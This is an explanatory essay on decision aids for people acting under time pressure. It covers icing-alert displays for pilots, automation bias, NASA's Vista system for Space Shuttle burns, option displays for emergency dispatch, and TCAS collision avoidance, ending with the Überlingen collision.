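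Despite its name, the status display also gave pilots a machine's diagnosis, such as ice on the tail, whereas the altitude plot on the Navy's display showed recorded data that the officer had to interpret. A pilot who believes the diagnosis and knows the two procedures has little left to decide, which helps to explain why false state information did so much harm. Still, pilots can check a claim about the tail against the shaking of the controls more easily than they can check an instruction to pull back.

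### How reliable the aid has to be

Bragg and colleagues chart stall rates of 30.00% for pilots with no aid, 18.08% with accurate information and 88.89% with inaccurate information. The chart does not show which display the aided pilots used, so its figures can't show how much worse the command display was. The figures can be used to estimate roughly whether an aid like this is worth having, though Bragg and colleagues do not make that calculation.

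If p is the share of the time that the aid is right, the expected percentage of stalls is

18.08 × p + 88.89 × (1 − p)

At 70% reliability, this comes to 12.7 + 26.7, or about 39%. That is worse than the 30% with no aid, even though the aid was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls in every 100 approaches, whereas inaccurate information added about 59. The aid therefore has to be right about five times for each time it is wrong. Setting the expression equal to 30 gives the break-even point:

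p = (88.89 − 30.00) ÷ (88.89 − 18.08) = 0.83

| Reliability of the aid | Expected stalls |
|---|---|
| 70% | 39% |
| 83% | 30% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 22% |
| 100% | 18% |

These figures are illustrative. The calculation assumes that right and wrong information would be spread evenly over easy and hard approaches, and that pilots would react the same way to a wrong display however often it was wrong. Pilots could come to trust a more reliable aid more, in which case each error would do more harm and the break-even point would be above 83%.

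The researchers chose the 70% figure for the experiment, so it doesn't measure how well the planned system would have worked. In computer simulations, the project's neural network estimated the severity of icing with very few large errors. But those simulations covered only steady, level flight, and they had ice on the wing and tail together, so they didn't test whether the network could tell wing ice from tail ice. A pilot needs to know which it is to choose between the two recoveries. When the team tried to measure the effects of ice on a real aircraft, turbulence seems to have distorted some of the results.

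### Automation bias and reasonable trust

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false message, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In one of their simulator experiments, published in 1998, airline pilots saw a false message that an engine was on fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not appeared, much as some of the *Vincennes*'s crew remembered the airliner diving.

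Following an aid that turns out to be wrong isn't always bias, though. In an invented example, ice on the wing and ice on the tail are equally common, and the pilot's own reading of the signs is right 80% of the time. The pilot thinks the ice is on the wing, but the aid, which is right 70% of the time, indicates the tail. If their mistakes are independent, the two possibilities have these weights:

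- ice on the wing, with the pilot right and the aid wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- ice on the tail, with the pilot wrong and the aid right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The chance that the ice is on the wing is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, so the pilot should overrule the aid. Suppose instead that the condition is unfamiliar and the pilot's own reading is right only 60% of the time. The weights become 0.18 and 0.28, the chance of ice on the wing falls to 39%, and the pilot should follow the aid. This may partly explain why wrong information did more harm in unfamiliar conditions, where pilots had good reason to rely on the aid and were less likely to notice when it was wrong.

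Even so, reasonable trust can't account for an overall stall rate of 39%. In classical decision theory, free information can't leave an agent who weighs it correctly worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. The stall rate would have been 30% if pilots had ignored the aid altogether, and about 22% if they had used it only when it was right. The excess over 30% suggests that they trusted the aid too much, although they had only 20 approaches in which to learn how much to trust it.

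A recommendation may also change how a person interprets the evidence. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* tested three versions of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. When the computer suggested a route before people had worked on the problem themselves, the suggestion influenced how they assessed the situation and the alternatives. Telling people to check the computer's advice is a weak safeguard if the advice has already shaped how they see the problem.

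Recommendations have another problem, unrelated to the user's psychology. Whether a diagnosis is correct depends only on where the ice is, but the best action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the ice is on the wing and a 40% chance that it is on the tail, but mistaking a tail stall for a wing stall would be twice as bad as the opposite mistake. The expected losses are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the wing procedure and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the tail procedure, so the machine should recommend the procedure for the less likely condition. A pilot who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether the machine has detected ice on the tail or is set to avoid the worse mistake, and might disagree with how its designers weighed the two mistakes. Doctors who receive treatment recommendations from AI systems can face the same problem.

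### When there is no time to interpret

Sarter and her colleagues add, however, that a command display may be preferable when a pilot has to respond to a problem at once, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action. They favour the status display if there is more time, or if a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an immediate correct response saves the aircraft 95% of the time, a wrong one saves it 10% of the time, and the aid is right 90% of the time. A pilot who follows a recommendation at once has a 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865 chance of recovering. A pilot with a status display catches half of the aid's errors and so acts correctly 95% of the time, which would give a chance of about 0.908 without any delay. But interpreting the display takes three more seconds. If each second lowers the chance of recovery by 0.01, the chance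 falls to about 0.878 and the status display is still slightly better. If each second lowers it by 0.03, the chance falls to about 0.818 and the recommendation is clearly better.

The 1985 hypothesis made no clear prediction about this case. A user given a single recommendation doesn't have to compare options, so this approach becomes more attractive as time gets shorter. That is why some collision-avoidance systems simply issue a command to climb or descend.

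Sarter and her colleagues give a stall as their example of an urgent problem, but with ice on the aircraft, the wrong response to a stall can also be fatal. One of their two conditions then favors recommending an action, and the other favors displaying the aircraft's state. The experiment can't show which condition should take priority, because it found that wrong recommendations did the most harm but didn't establish how many seconds the right ones saved.

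Expertise doesn't remove the conflict. In the recognition-primed model, an expert who recognises a tail stall thinks of the response almost at once, so a recommendation saves very little time. A recommendation saves more time for a pilot who has never experienced a tail stall, but that pilot is also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Training could reduce the need for either display. *Development and Utility of a Piloted Flight Simulator for Icing Effects Training* (Ratvasky, Ranaudo and colleagues, 2003) describes a simulator NASA was developing to teach pilots to recognise and recover from the effects of ice. A pilot who has felt the controls shake in a simulated tail stall has at least one pattern to compare with the display.

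### Showing how sure the aid is

A figure such as "70% reliable" describes an aid's average performance, so a pilot can't use it to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a changing estimate of the aid's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice. All of them knew its overall reliability, and fifteen also received continual updates of the confidence estimate.

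Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, much as the fire commander at the plastics factory did when the smoke did not turn white.

The stall figures from the earlier experiment suggest how much such a display might reduce stalls without making the aid more accurate. Suppose a 70% reliable aid is really 90% reliable on half of the approaches and 50% reliable on the other half. If pilots can tell which is which, they can follow it on the first half, where about 25% of approaches would end in a stall, and ignore it on the second, where 30% would. The average is about 28%, slightly below the 30% expected without the aid and well below the 39% expected if pilots treat all its advice alike. But this works only if the confidence figures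 are accurate, since displaying high confidence in wrong advice would make matters worse.

McGuirl and Sarter's experiment had no group without an aid, so it does not show that pilots with the updated aid do better than pilots with no aid. Later research has had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of people managing uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser, found that confidence information did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload, but that showing the basis for the advice did improve accuracy.

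The results may conflict because participants in some of the more favourable studies of graded warnings had a second task at the same time. A quick indication of whether to trust the advice is more useful to people who are too busy to check it directly. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were busy flying an approach, so their result fits this explanation. It remains a conjecture until an experiment varies both the second task and the confidence display.

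### Other comparisons of information with recommendations

Crocoll and Coury had found a similar result outside the cockpit in a 1990 experiment. They asked people to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some saw information about the aircraft's status, some saw a recommendation and some saw both. All the aids worked about equally well when they were reliable, but wrong recommendations hurt performance much more than wrong status information did.

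Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made a more detailed comparison, in which eighteen participants in a simulated command post chose which friendly unit should attack which target. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of possible attacks to a single choice. Reliable aids sped up decisions. When an aid that was usually right made a mistake, accuracy fell more with any of the three advisory aids than with the information aid. When the aid was less reliable overall, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds. Displaying information instead of advice therefore protects only partially against an aid's mistakes, and it may not help much if the information is often wrong.

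The experiment is one of the few that bear on option displays, which the fireground hypothesis predicted would fail. When the advice was wrong, the ranked list had the same weakness as the single recommendation. However, a ranking already suggests which option to take, so the result doesn't show how people would use an unranked list. The hypothesis also concerned experienced people facing a familiar kind of problem, whereas participants in a laboratory task have had little chance to learn patterns.

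*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of the work, people performed better and had a lower workload in routine conditions, but when the machine failed, they performed worse and had less situation awareness. These harms were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the difference between the two icing displays.

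Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this rule holds in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't reliably infer how people will perform in a complex system from mostly simpler tasks. They later looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Plant operators work in crews, with procedures and many other instruments, which may help them catch errors that a lone laboratory participant would miss. The icing pilots were professionals performing a realistic task, so their results are more relevant to emergencies than most laboratory work, but each had to deal with the ice alone.

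More recent research suggests that designers may not have to choose between the two kinds of support. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested aids for pilots who have to divert to another airport, a decision they usually have minutes to make. One aid recommended an airport and then helped the pilot evaluate it. Another supported the pilot's own reasoning throughout the flight by drawing attention to nearby airports and their conditions before the pilot had to choose. The 32 professional pilots decided faster when they had this continuous support together with recommendations, and the support helped them consider matters that the system did not cover. When a recommendation appeared, they already understood the situation well enough to judge it for themselves.

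## Displays that calculate for the user: Space Shuttle consoles and emergency dispatch

Much of the case against comparing options in an emergency is that people take too long to do it. A commander would need minutes to score several plans for a house fire, but a computer that already held the scores could compare them in a fraction of a second. Defenders of classical decision theory can therefore accept the findings about people from the fireground interviews and argue that a computer should do the comparing.

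Two research groups built displays on this principle. In the early 1990s, Eric Horvitz, Matthew Barry and others wrote software for NASA's flight controllers that calculated expected utilities to rank actions and, later, to choose which readings to bring to a controller's attention. From about 2009, researchers at the MITRE Corporation and Indiana University simulated the outcomes of each possible response to an emergency and graphed them.

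### Engine trouble during a burn

The Space Shuttle had two large manoeuvring engines that it fired to enter and leave orbit. Engineers at Mission Control in Houston monitored each firing, called a burn, by reading pressures, temperatures and valve positions. If an engine seemed to be failing, they had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to return to Earth.

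The controllers' old screen was crowded, and they had to call up other screens to see how a reading had changed over time. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, point out that a computer can show a reading it already has at practically no cost, but the controller still needs time to read it. They begin with a version of expected utility that includes the delay:

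EU(A, t) = P(H₁) × U(A, H₁, t) + … + P(Hₙ) × U(A, Hₙ, t)

Here H₁ to Hₙ are the possible conditions of the engine, such as a propellant failure or a broken sensor, and U(A, H, t) is the utility of taking action A after a delay of t if the condition is H. The loss from delay therefore depends on the fault. A ten-second delay may be disastrous during a propellant failure but harmless if only a sensor is broken. To estimate this loss, the researchers asked an expert how the chance of damaging or blowing up an engine would rise if a burn continued during a propellant failure.

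### The value of showing one reading

The computer receives every reading, while the controller sees only what is on the screen. Horvitz and Barry ask how much better or worse the controller's decision would be if the screen showed one more item. They call the answer the expected value of displayed information, or EVDI. If E is what the screen already shows and e is the extra item, then

EVDI(e) = Σ P(A | E + e) × EU(A, t(E + e)) − Σ P(A | E) × EU(A, t(E))

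P(A | E) is the chance that this particular user takes action A after seeing E, and t(E) is the delay from reading it. Σ is the sum over all the actions. The computer works out each EU from all the readings, including those the user can't see. The first sum is the expected result with the item on the screen, and the second is the same without it. The item belongs on the screen only if the difference is positive.

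In an invented example, the computer calculates a 0.9 chance of a propellant failure and a 0.1 chance of a faulty sensor. On a scale from 0 to 100, stopping the burn is worth 90 if the failure is real and 60 if the sensor is faulty. Continuing is worth 0 if the failure is real and 100 if the sensor is faulty. Stopping therefore has an expected utility of 87, and continuing has 10. Each second of delay lowers both expected utilities by 2 points.

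The computer also has a graph of the tank pressure over the last minute. The graph correctly suggests a real failure, but it takes four seconds to read.

| | Experienced controller | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the burn without the graph | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chance of stopping the burn with the graph | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility without the graph | 79.3 | 63.9 |
| Expected utility with the graph, ignoring delay | 85.5 | 83.2 |
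| Expected utility with the graph, after four seconds | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Value of showing the graph | −1.8 | +11.3 |

The computer should show the graph to the trainee but not to the experienced controller, even though the graph is accurate, relevant and would make the experienced controller more likely to choose correctly. If each second of delay took off only 1 point, the computer should show the graph to both of them.

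Accurately displaying a sensor's reading can also do harm, even when it takes no time to read. Suppose one sensor shows low pressure, and the computer has determined from three others that the sensor is broken. A controller who sees only the low reading might shut down a healthy engine. Classical decision theory holds that free information can't hurt a careful reasoner on average across all the readings that might have turned up, but here the computer already has the actual reading and can detect that it is misleading. Similarly, the military code that an operator saw aboard the *Vincennes* was probably a genuine signal from a different aircraft.

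Horvitz and Barry also define a simpler measure, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). It assumes the user draws the same conclusions as the computer from whatever is on the screen. An item that wouldn't change this user's action has an EVRI of zero, and time spent reading it is a loss. They thought EVRI suited live missions, where only experts made decisions, and EVDI suited training.

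### Predicting what the user will do

To calculate EVDI, the computer needs a model of the user as well as the engine. Horvitz and Barry modeled the engine with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which updates the chance of each fault as readings come in. To model trainees, the researchers asked expert trainers to remove the connections a trainee wouldn't know about from this network, which the trainers found fairly natural. Predicting what a trainee would do with those beliefs was harder, because people don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. The researchers tried assuming that trainees did, and also tried the weaker assumption that trainees are more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility.

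Choosing the best screen also takes a lot of computation, because twenty readings can make more than a million different screens. One of the shortcuts was to judge each reading separately, but this can miss a pair that is useful only together. For example, a pressure may look normal until the controller also sees the temperature.

An incomplete list of faults would be more dangerous. If a reading is evidence only for a fault that the designers left out, the computer gives it no value. The captain who pulled his crew out of the hot, quiet room was reacting to details that didn't fit any fire he had in mind. If a program had chosen his information by EVRI and its hypotheses hadn't included a basement fire, it could have given those details no value.

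Horvitz and Barry knew that their models could be incomplete, and wanted future versions to estimate how reliable their own diagnoses were. As a precaution, they let controllers call up any reading, and the prototype that used EVRI coloured the important readings without removing the others.

### The system in Mission Control

The Vista project began in 1991, and the second version of its program went into service at Mission Control in 1993. When the chance of a fault rose above a small threshold, the program listed the possible faults in order of probability. It could also enlarge the panel for the affected engine, and it ranked the possible actions by expected utility.

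Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe only four actions in *Vista Goes Online*. The controller could continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup arrangements. A bar showed the utility of each action. This was an option display, but it came very close to recommending an action, since the designers assumed that controllers would choose the one with the longest bar.

The utilities came from a survey of the flight controllers who monitored these burns, and they represented what experienced controllers felt was the right response to each fault. The program then weighted those responses by the probability of each fault. The calculation was classical, but its values came largely from the kind of judgement that the recognition-primed decision model describes. The computer's main contribution was to keep track of the probabilities, including the chance that a sensor had failed.

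Dividing the work between the controller and the network made sense. Barry and colleagues considered diagnosis fairly straightforward for an experienced controller when the sensors worked. It became much harder if an earlier failure had disabled some of them, but the network could still make an estimate from the others.

A riskier feature let the program stop updating its diagnosis once the probability passed a level the user chose, because some faults produce clear signs at first and then start to look like something else. This protects a correct first diagnosis from misleading later readings, but it also stops the program from correcting a wrong one. Naval officers in the simulator tended to hold on to a first assessment too long, so freezing the diagnosis is safe only if early signs are more reliable than later ones.

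Barry and colleagues report that the program's probabilities and utilities worked extremely well in testing, and Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic. Neither paper describes an experiment comparing controllers' decisions with and without Vista. In 1995, the colour highlighting based on EVRI was still in a prototype for the third version.

The system's use in Mission Control is some evidence against the prediction that people under time pressure would ignore computed options. But the Shuttle was an unusually favourable setting because the engineers, unlike a fire commander arriving at an unfamiliar building, knew the possible faults and the valid responses in advance.

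EVRI also complicates the choice between displaying state information and displaying options. It uses a full comparison of actions to decide which facts to show, but the user never has to see that comparison. An expert could recognise the fault from the highlighted reading and act, as in the recognition-primed model. Designers can therefore reject the classical procedure for people and still use it in the software that chooses what to display.

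### Simulating each possible response

The MITRE group took a more direct approach and showed users the options themselves. One of its members, Gary L. Klein, is not the Gary Klein of the fireground study. The group argued that people can know exactly what is happening and still choose badly. The emergency responders they spoke to disagreed and said, "Just give us more situation awareness and we will make better decisions." The group introduced the term "option awareness" for a person's understanding of how good each available option is relative to the others.

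Drury, Klein and colleagues, in *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, explain how they calculate this for a dispatcher who can send between zero and five fire trucks. For each number of trucks, the computer simulates the emergency many times. It varies things the dispatcher can't know or control, such as the initial size of the fire, the traffic and how many of the trucks get through. Every run receives a cost, which adds together:

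- the cost of sending the trucks
- damage to property
- deaths and injuries
- the harm done if another emergency soon needs the same trucks

The display then draws a box plot for each number of trucks, showing the median result, the range containing the middle half of the results, and the extremes. In one of the researchers' examples, people are stranded on a second-floor awning. Sending one truck has the lowest median cost and the lowest cost in both the best and worst cases, so the user can quickly see that it is the best choice.

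Other cases require a choice between a good average and a tolerable worst case. In this invented example, the costs are in thousands of dollars:

| Trucks sent | Small fire (70% likely) | Medium fire (20%) | Large fire (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 300 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 150 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 55 | 70 | 49.5 |

Under classical decision theory, sending two trucks is the best choice if utility falls in proportion to cost. Drury and colleagues argue that the option with the best average can be a poor choice when nobody knows the probabilities. They prefer a "robust" option, one that gives an acceptable result under the widest range of conditions. If any cost below 100 is acceptable, the robust option is to send three trucks. Three trucks would also have the lower expected cost, at 52 against 57, if the chance of a large fire were 20% and the chance of a small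 one were 60%.

The computer examines every option, as classical decision theory requires, but the user can then satisfice by looking for a robust option, one that is good enough across many possible futures.

### Forty simulated emergencies

Mark Pfaff, Klein, Drury and three colleagues published four studies of these displays in 2013. In the study with the clearest comparison, participants decided how many police or fire vehicles to send to each of 40 simulated emergencies, including fires, riots and burglaries. One group saw only a description of the situation, while the other also saw how each number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes.

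According to Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013), the group with options sent the correct number of vehicles 67% of the time, compared with 42% for the group without, which tended to send too few. The group with options was also much more confident, and it took about the same time even though it had more to look at.

In *Real-time Decision Making in Urgent Events*, co-written with Drury and Klein, Comfort, Colella and colleagues (2013) report that up to about a third of the participants across the four studies had emergency response experience. On relatively simple emergencies, the studies found that these participants did not perform significantly differently from the others. Comfort and colleagues also say that the displays made decisions faster, but the 40-emergency study didn't find this, so any gain in speed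 must come from the other experiments.

Greater confidence is a mixed benefit. The people with options still gave the wrong answer a third of the time. If they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, they might be slower to try another response in a real emergency when the first wasn't working.

### How much of the fireground hypothesis survives

The 1985 hypothesis predicted that people under time pressure would ignore option displays or perform worse with them. In the dispatch study they did neither. The comparison was a fair test of the hypothesis because both groups had the state information and only one had the options. This result makes it hard to maintain a general claim that options hinder people.

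The experiment also casts doubt on part of the reasoning behind the hypothesis. Klein's fireground team pictured a user going back to a slow, deliberate comparison. A row of box plots doesn't require that, because a person can see which box is lowest without scoring anything. Drury and colleagues make the same argument, saying that the graph lets people rely on recognising visual patterns and saves them from imagining each option in turn. The extra information didn't slow people down, which fits their view.

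But the hypothesis was mainly about experts, and most of the participants weren't experts. The lack of a difference between those with and without experience is only weak evidence that experts would benefit as much, because a real difference is easy to miss when one group is small, and "experience of emergency response" can mean far less than the fire officers' long careers. The task may not have drawn on expertise either. Fire officers learn from experience what a fire is likely to do, but not the exact costs that a simulation assigns to a damaged house or an unavailable truck.

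The scoring method makes this problem worse. In *A principled method of scenario design for testing emergency response decision-making*, Drury, More and colleagues (2009) built test scenarios by first working out the consequences of each possible decision. They then designed situations where those consequences conflicted, such as a small fire in a crowded area, where property damage would be low and injuries high. If the 2013 study used the same approach, the "correct" number of vehicles was the one that did best in the model behind the display. The group with options could therefore see something close to the answer key, while the other group had to guess the relative weights of property and lives in the model. The second group's tendency to send too few vehicles might show poor judgement, or different assumptions about those weights.

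Time pressure also matters. The researchers timed their participants but did not make delay harmful. A stronger test would use a fire that grew while people read the screen, and would give some participants 10 seconds and others two minutes. If the display's advantage disappeared at 10 seconds, the hypothesis would still hold for the situations it was meant for.

The list of options was also complete. A dispatcher who can send from zero to five trucks has six choices and can't overlook any of them. Showing the results of all six solves the problem of choosing among them, but the experiment didn't address the problem of the lieutenant at the overpass, who never thought of a rope.

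The result therefore refutes the hypothesis as a general rule about option displays. The dispatch study didn't test the narrower claim that an expert who recognises the situation and has only seconds to act gains little from seeing other options, so that claim could still be true.

### An airport fire with 288 options

Comfort and colleagues tried to bring the method closer to real emergencies by working with the fire and rescue department of a major international airport. They interviewed 22 of its 37 members, from the chief to ordinary firefighters. Together they developed a scenario in which the driver of an aircraft tug falls ill and crashes into the wing of a full passenger plane at the gate. The fuel tank ruptures, the spilled fuel catches fire, and smoke spreads through the jetway into the terminal.

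The researchers turned the interviews into a Bayesian network with six decisions: whether the commander should concentrate on the aircraft, the terminal or both; what to do about the spilled fuel; what to do about anything that might ignite it; and whether to evacuate the passengers, the tug driver and the terminal. Each decision had two to four options, which made 288 combinations. The computer ran each combination 100 times with different values for the uncertain conditions, 28,800 runs in all. It scored the results on casualties, property damage, operating costs and disruption to the airport, and displayed the ten best combinations as box plots.

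Users could also enter their own plan and see it beside the ten. This suits fire commanders, who usually have one action in mind, because the computer simulates that action a hundred times so they don't have to imagine the result themselves. Starting with the user's own plan may also limit the effect found among flight planners, whose assessment of a problem shifted when they saw the computer's suggestion first.

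The options came only from the interviews. Firefighters who no longer thought of rope as a rescue tool wouldn't have mentioned it, and the computer couldn't have added it. The network can still find a good combination of familiar steps that nobody had considered together. It is also limited to this one scenario, and the researchers acknowledge that an evacuation for another reason could require choices the model doesn't contain, such as whether to use the jetway or the emergency slides.

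After a demonstration in June 2012, twelve responders rated the prototype on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It would be useful for training | 4.92 |
| It would be useful in an emergency operations centre | 4.25 |
| It would be useful in a large regional exercise | 4.00 |
| It would help me make more effective decisions | 3.67 |
| It would be useful in a large real event | 3.50 |

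These are opinions about a demonstration, so they don't show whether the tool would improve anyone's decisions. The responders were most enthusiastic about using it for training and least enthusiastic about using it in a real regional disaster. Several doubted that firefighters could use such a tool during a response, since their vehicles didn't yet carry laptops. They suggested that staff at an operations centre could interpret the results and pass them on by radio.

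The sliders for entering probabilities got the prototype's lowest usability rating, 3.25, just above neutral, and some responders suggested check boxes instead. One said that "either something exists or it doesn't", and that putting a value on it in the heat of the moment was very hard. The computer did the arithmetic, but responders still had to make some of the difficult judgements themselves, with little time to do so.

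### Option displays in an operations room

Emergency managers used two related displays for a week in October 2012, in a simulation of a radioactive bomb attack on a university campus. The managers worked in their real-life roles while students played the public and posted messages about the attack (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013, *Sympathetic Decisions*).

One display helped managers borrow vehicles from neighbouring areas. It showed how soon each combination of vehicles would arrive and how much of a burden the loan would put on the lenders. In one example, four ways of borrowing eleven fire trucks had the same arrival times but put very different burdens on the lenders. Managers normally found this out by telephoning their counterparts, and didn't always call everyone. They valued the comparison, but some complained that the display didn't show the current state of the vehicles. Drury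 and colleagues concluded that users need both displays that compare options and displays that show the current situation.

The other display was meant to help public affairs staff choose what to communicate. The researchers had no time to build a model that forecast the effect of each message, so the display showed only how much negative emotion people were expressing about each topic. They acknowledge that this was information about the situation, and it was well received. "This tells me when to communicate," staff said. Topics changed so quickly that staff had little time to weigh one against another, which is consistent with the 1985 hypothesis. But these observations come from a single exercise without a comparison group.

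### Forecasts that change on the way

The model can also be wrong in a real emergency. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulation that used travel times for an incident in Hong Kong on the evening of 30 January 2025. The forecast was 712 seconds for an ambulance from one depot and 802 seconds from another, so a display that ranked depots by forecast would have put the first at the top. In the simulation, the first ambulance took 932 seconds and the second took 792, so the ambulance with the shorter forecast arrived 140 seconds later than the other.

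A box plot would have represented the uncertainty better than a single forecast, because it might have shown that the two ranges overlapped. But the range also comes from a model, and it will be too narrow if the model's data leave out a certain kind of traffic jam. The icing experiment showed that people can do worse with a wrong display than with none.

USC Viterbi's *Every Second Counts* (2025), an account of research with the New York City Fire Department, explains that dispatch records reflect the rules in force when the department collected them. Researchers therefore have to go beyond the data to predict what would happen under a new rule. An option display also has to go beyond the data when it shows the likely result of a response that dispatchers have rarely tried, and dispatchers' own experience helps them least in those cases.

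The department is nevertheless moving towards using such tools. In May 2026 it and Columbia University announced that they would develop and deploy new dispatching and simulation tools, according to Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026). The tools should help the department assign ambulances and test changes in simulation before making them. Computed options suit dispatch better than the fireground because the dispatcher already works at a screen and the computer has a list of every available ambulance.

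## Collision warnings in the cockpit: when an order works better than information

A dispatcher chooses vehicles alone, but when two airliners are on a collision course, the right move for each crew depends on what the other does, and they have less than a minute to act. Airliners therefore carry a device that first shows the crew where the other aircraft is and then, if the danger continues, orders a climb or a descent.

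TCAS II is the version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that gives pilots orders. According to *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires it on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or can carry more than 19 passengers.

### From a radio signal to an order

TCAS II interrogates transponders, as the *Vincennes* did. When another aircraft comes close, TCAS II sends a radio signal to that aircraft's transponder once a second, and the reply contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS II calculates the distance from how long the reply takes and finds the direction with a directional antenna.

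A booklet that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, published in 2011 explains the next step. The unit estimates how many seconds remain until the aircraft are closest, a quantity called tau:

tau = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 50 seconds from their closest approach. The warning unit also calculates when they will reach the same altitude, and gives an alert only if both times are below a threshold. If the aircraft are closing very slowly, it uses fixed limits on distance and altitude instead, because a warning based on time alone would come too late.

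| Own altitude in feet | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

A traffic advisory gives the crew information about another aircraft. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on a screen that also shows its relative altitude. The crew looks for the aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. A resolution advisory is an order, despite its name. The voice calls "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and a green arc on the vertical-speed dial shows how fast to climb or descend.

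The unit chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both flight paths forward and calculating how much separation each maneuver would produce. It normally selects the maneuver that produces more, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second.

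At most cruising altitudes, the collision warning system aims for 600 feet of vertical separation. With 35 seconds' warning, a crew that starts climbing after 5 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 750 feet, even if the other aircraft stays level. If the crew spends 20 seconds discussing the order before climbing, it gains only about 375 feet.

### Two crews who must choose differently

Suppose TCAS II gave only traffic advisories, and two crews at the same altitude both decided to act. Each can climb or descend:

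| | Crew B climbs | Crew B descends |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A climbs | Still in danger | Safe |
| Crew A descends | Safe | Still in danger |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both crews want to avoid a collision, and either can climb while the other descends, but neither crew can ensure this alone. If each crew tosses a coin, both climb with probability 0.25 and both descend with probability 0.25, so they make the same manoeuvre half the time.

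Training every crew to respond in the same way makes the problem worse, because two crews are then more likely to choose the same manoeuvre. If each crew independently climbs with probability p and otherwise descends, the chance that they choose the same manoeuvre is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.82 when p is 0.9. Better information about the aircraft doesn't solve the problem either, because two crews with perfect displays still see mirror images of the same situation. Calculating expected utility doesn't help, because if crew A thinks crew B is equally likely to climb or descend, climbing and descending have the same expected utility for crew A.

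The two crews need to be given different roles. When one TCAS II unit selects a climb, it sends the other a message that restricts it to a descent. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and selects first, and the other then takes the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. The number is arbitrary, but it always differs between two aircraft, so it can break the tie.

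### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 with two pilots aboard was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet with working TCAS II units, and their paths crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened.

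One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the system had disconnected his visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. He was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport, and didn't notice the conflict in time. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw it about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times.

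| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | – |
| 36 | Pilot begins the descent; TCAS order to climb | TCAS order to descend; captain starts to comply within about two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS order to descend faster |
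| 13 | – | Crew reports "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS order to climb faster | – |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

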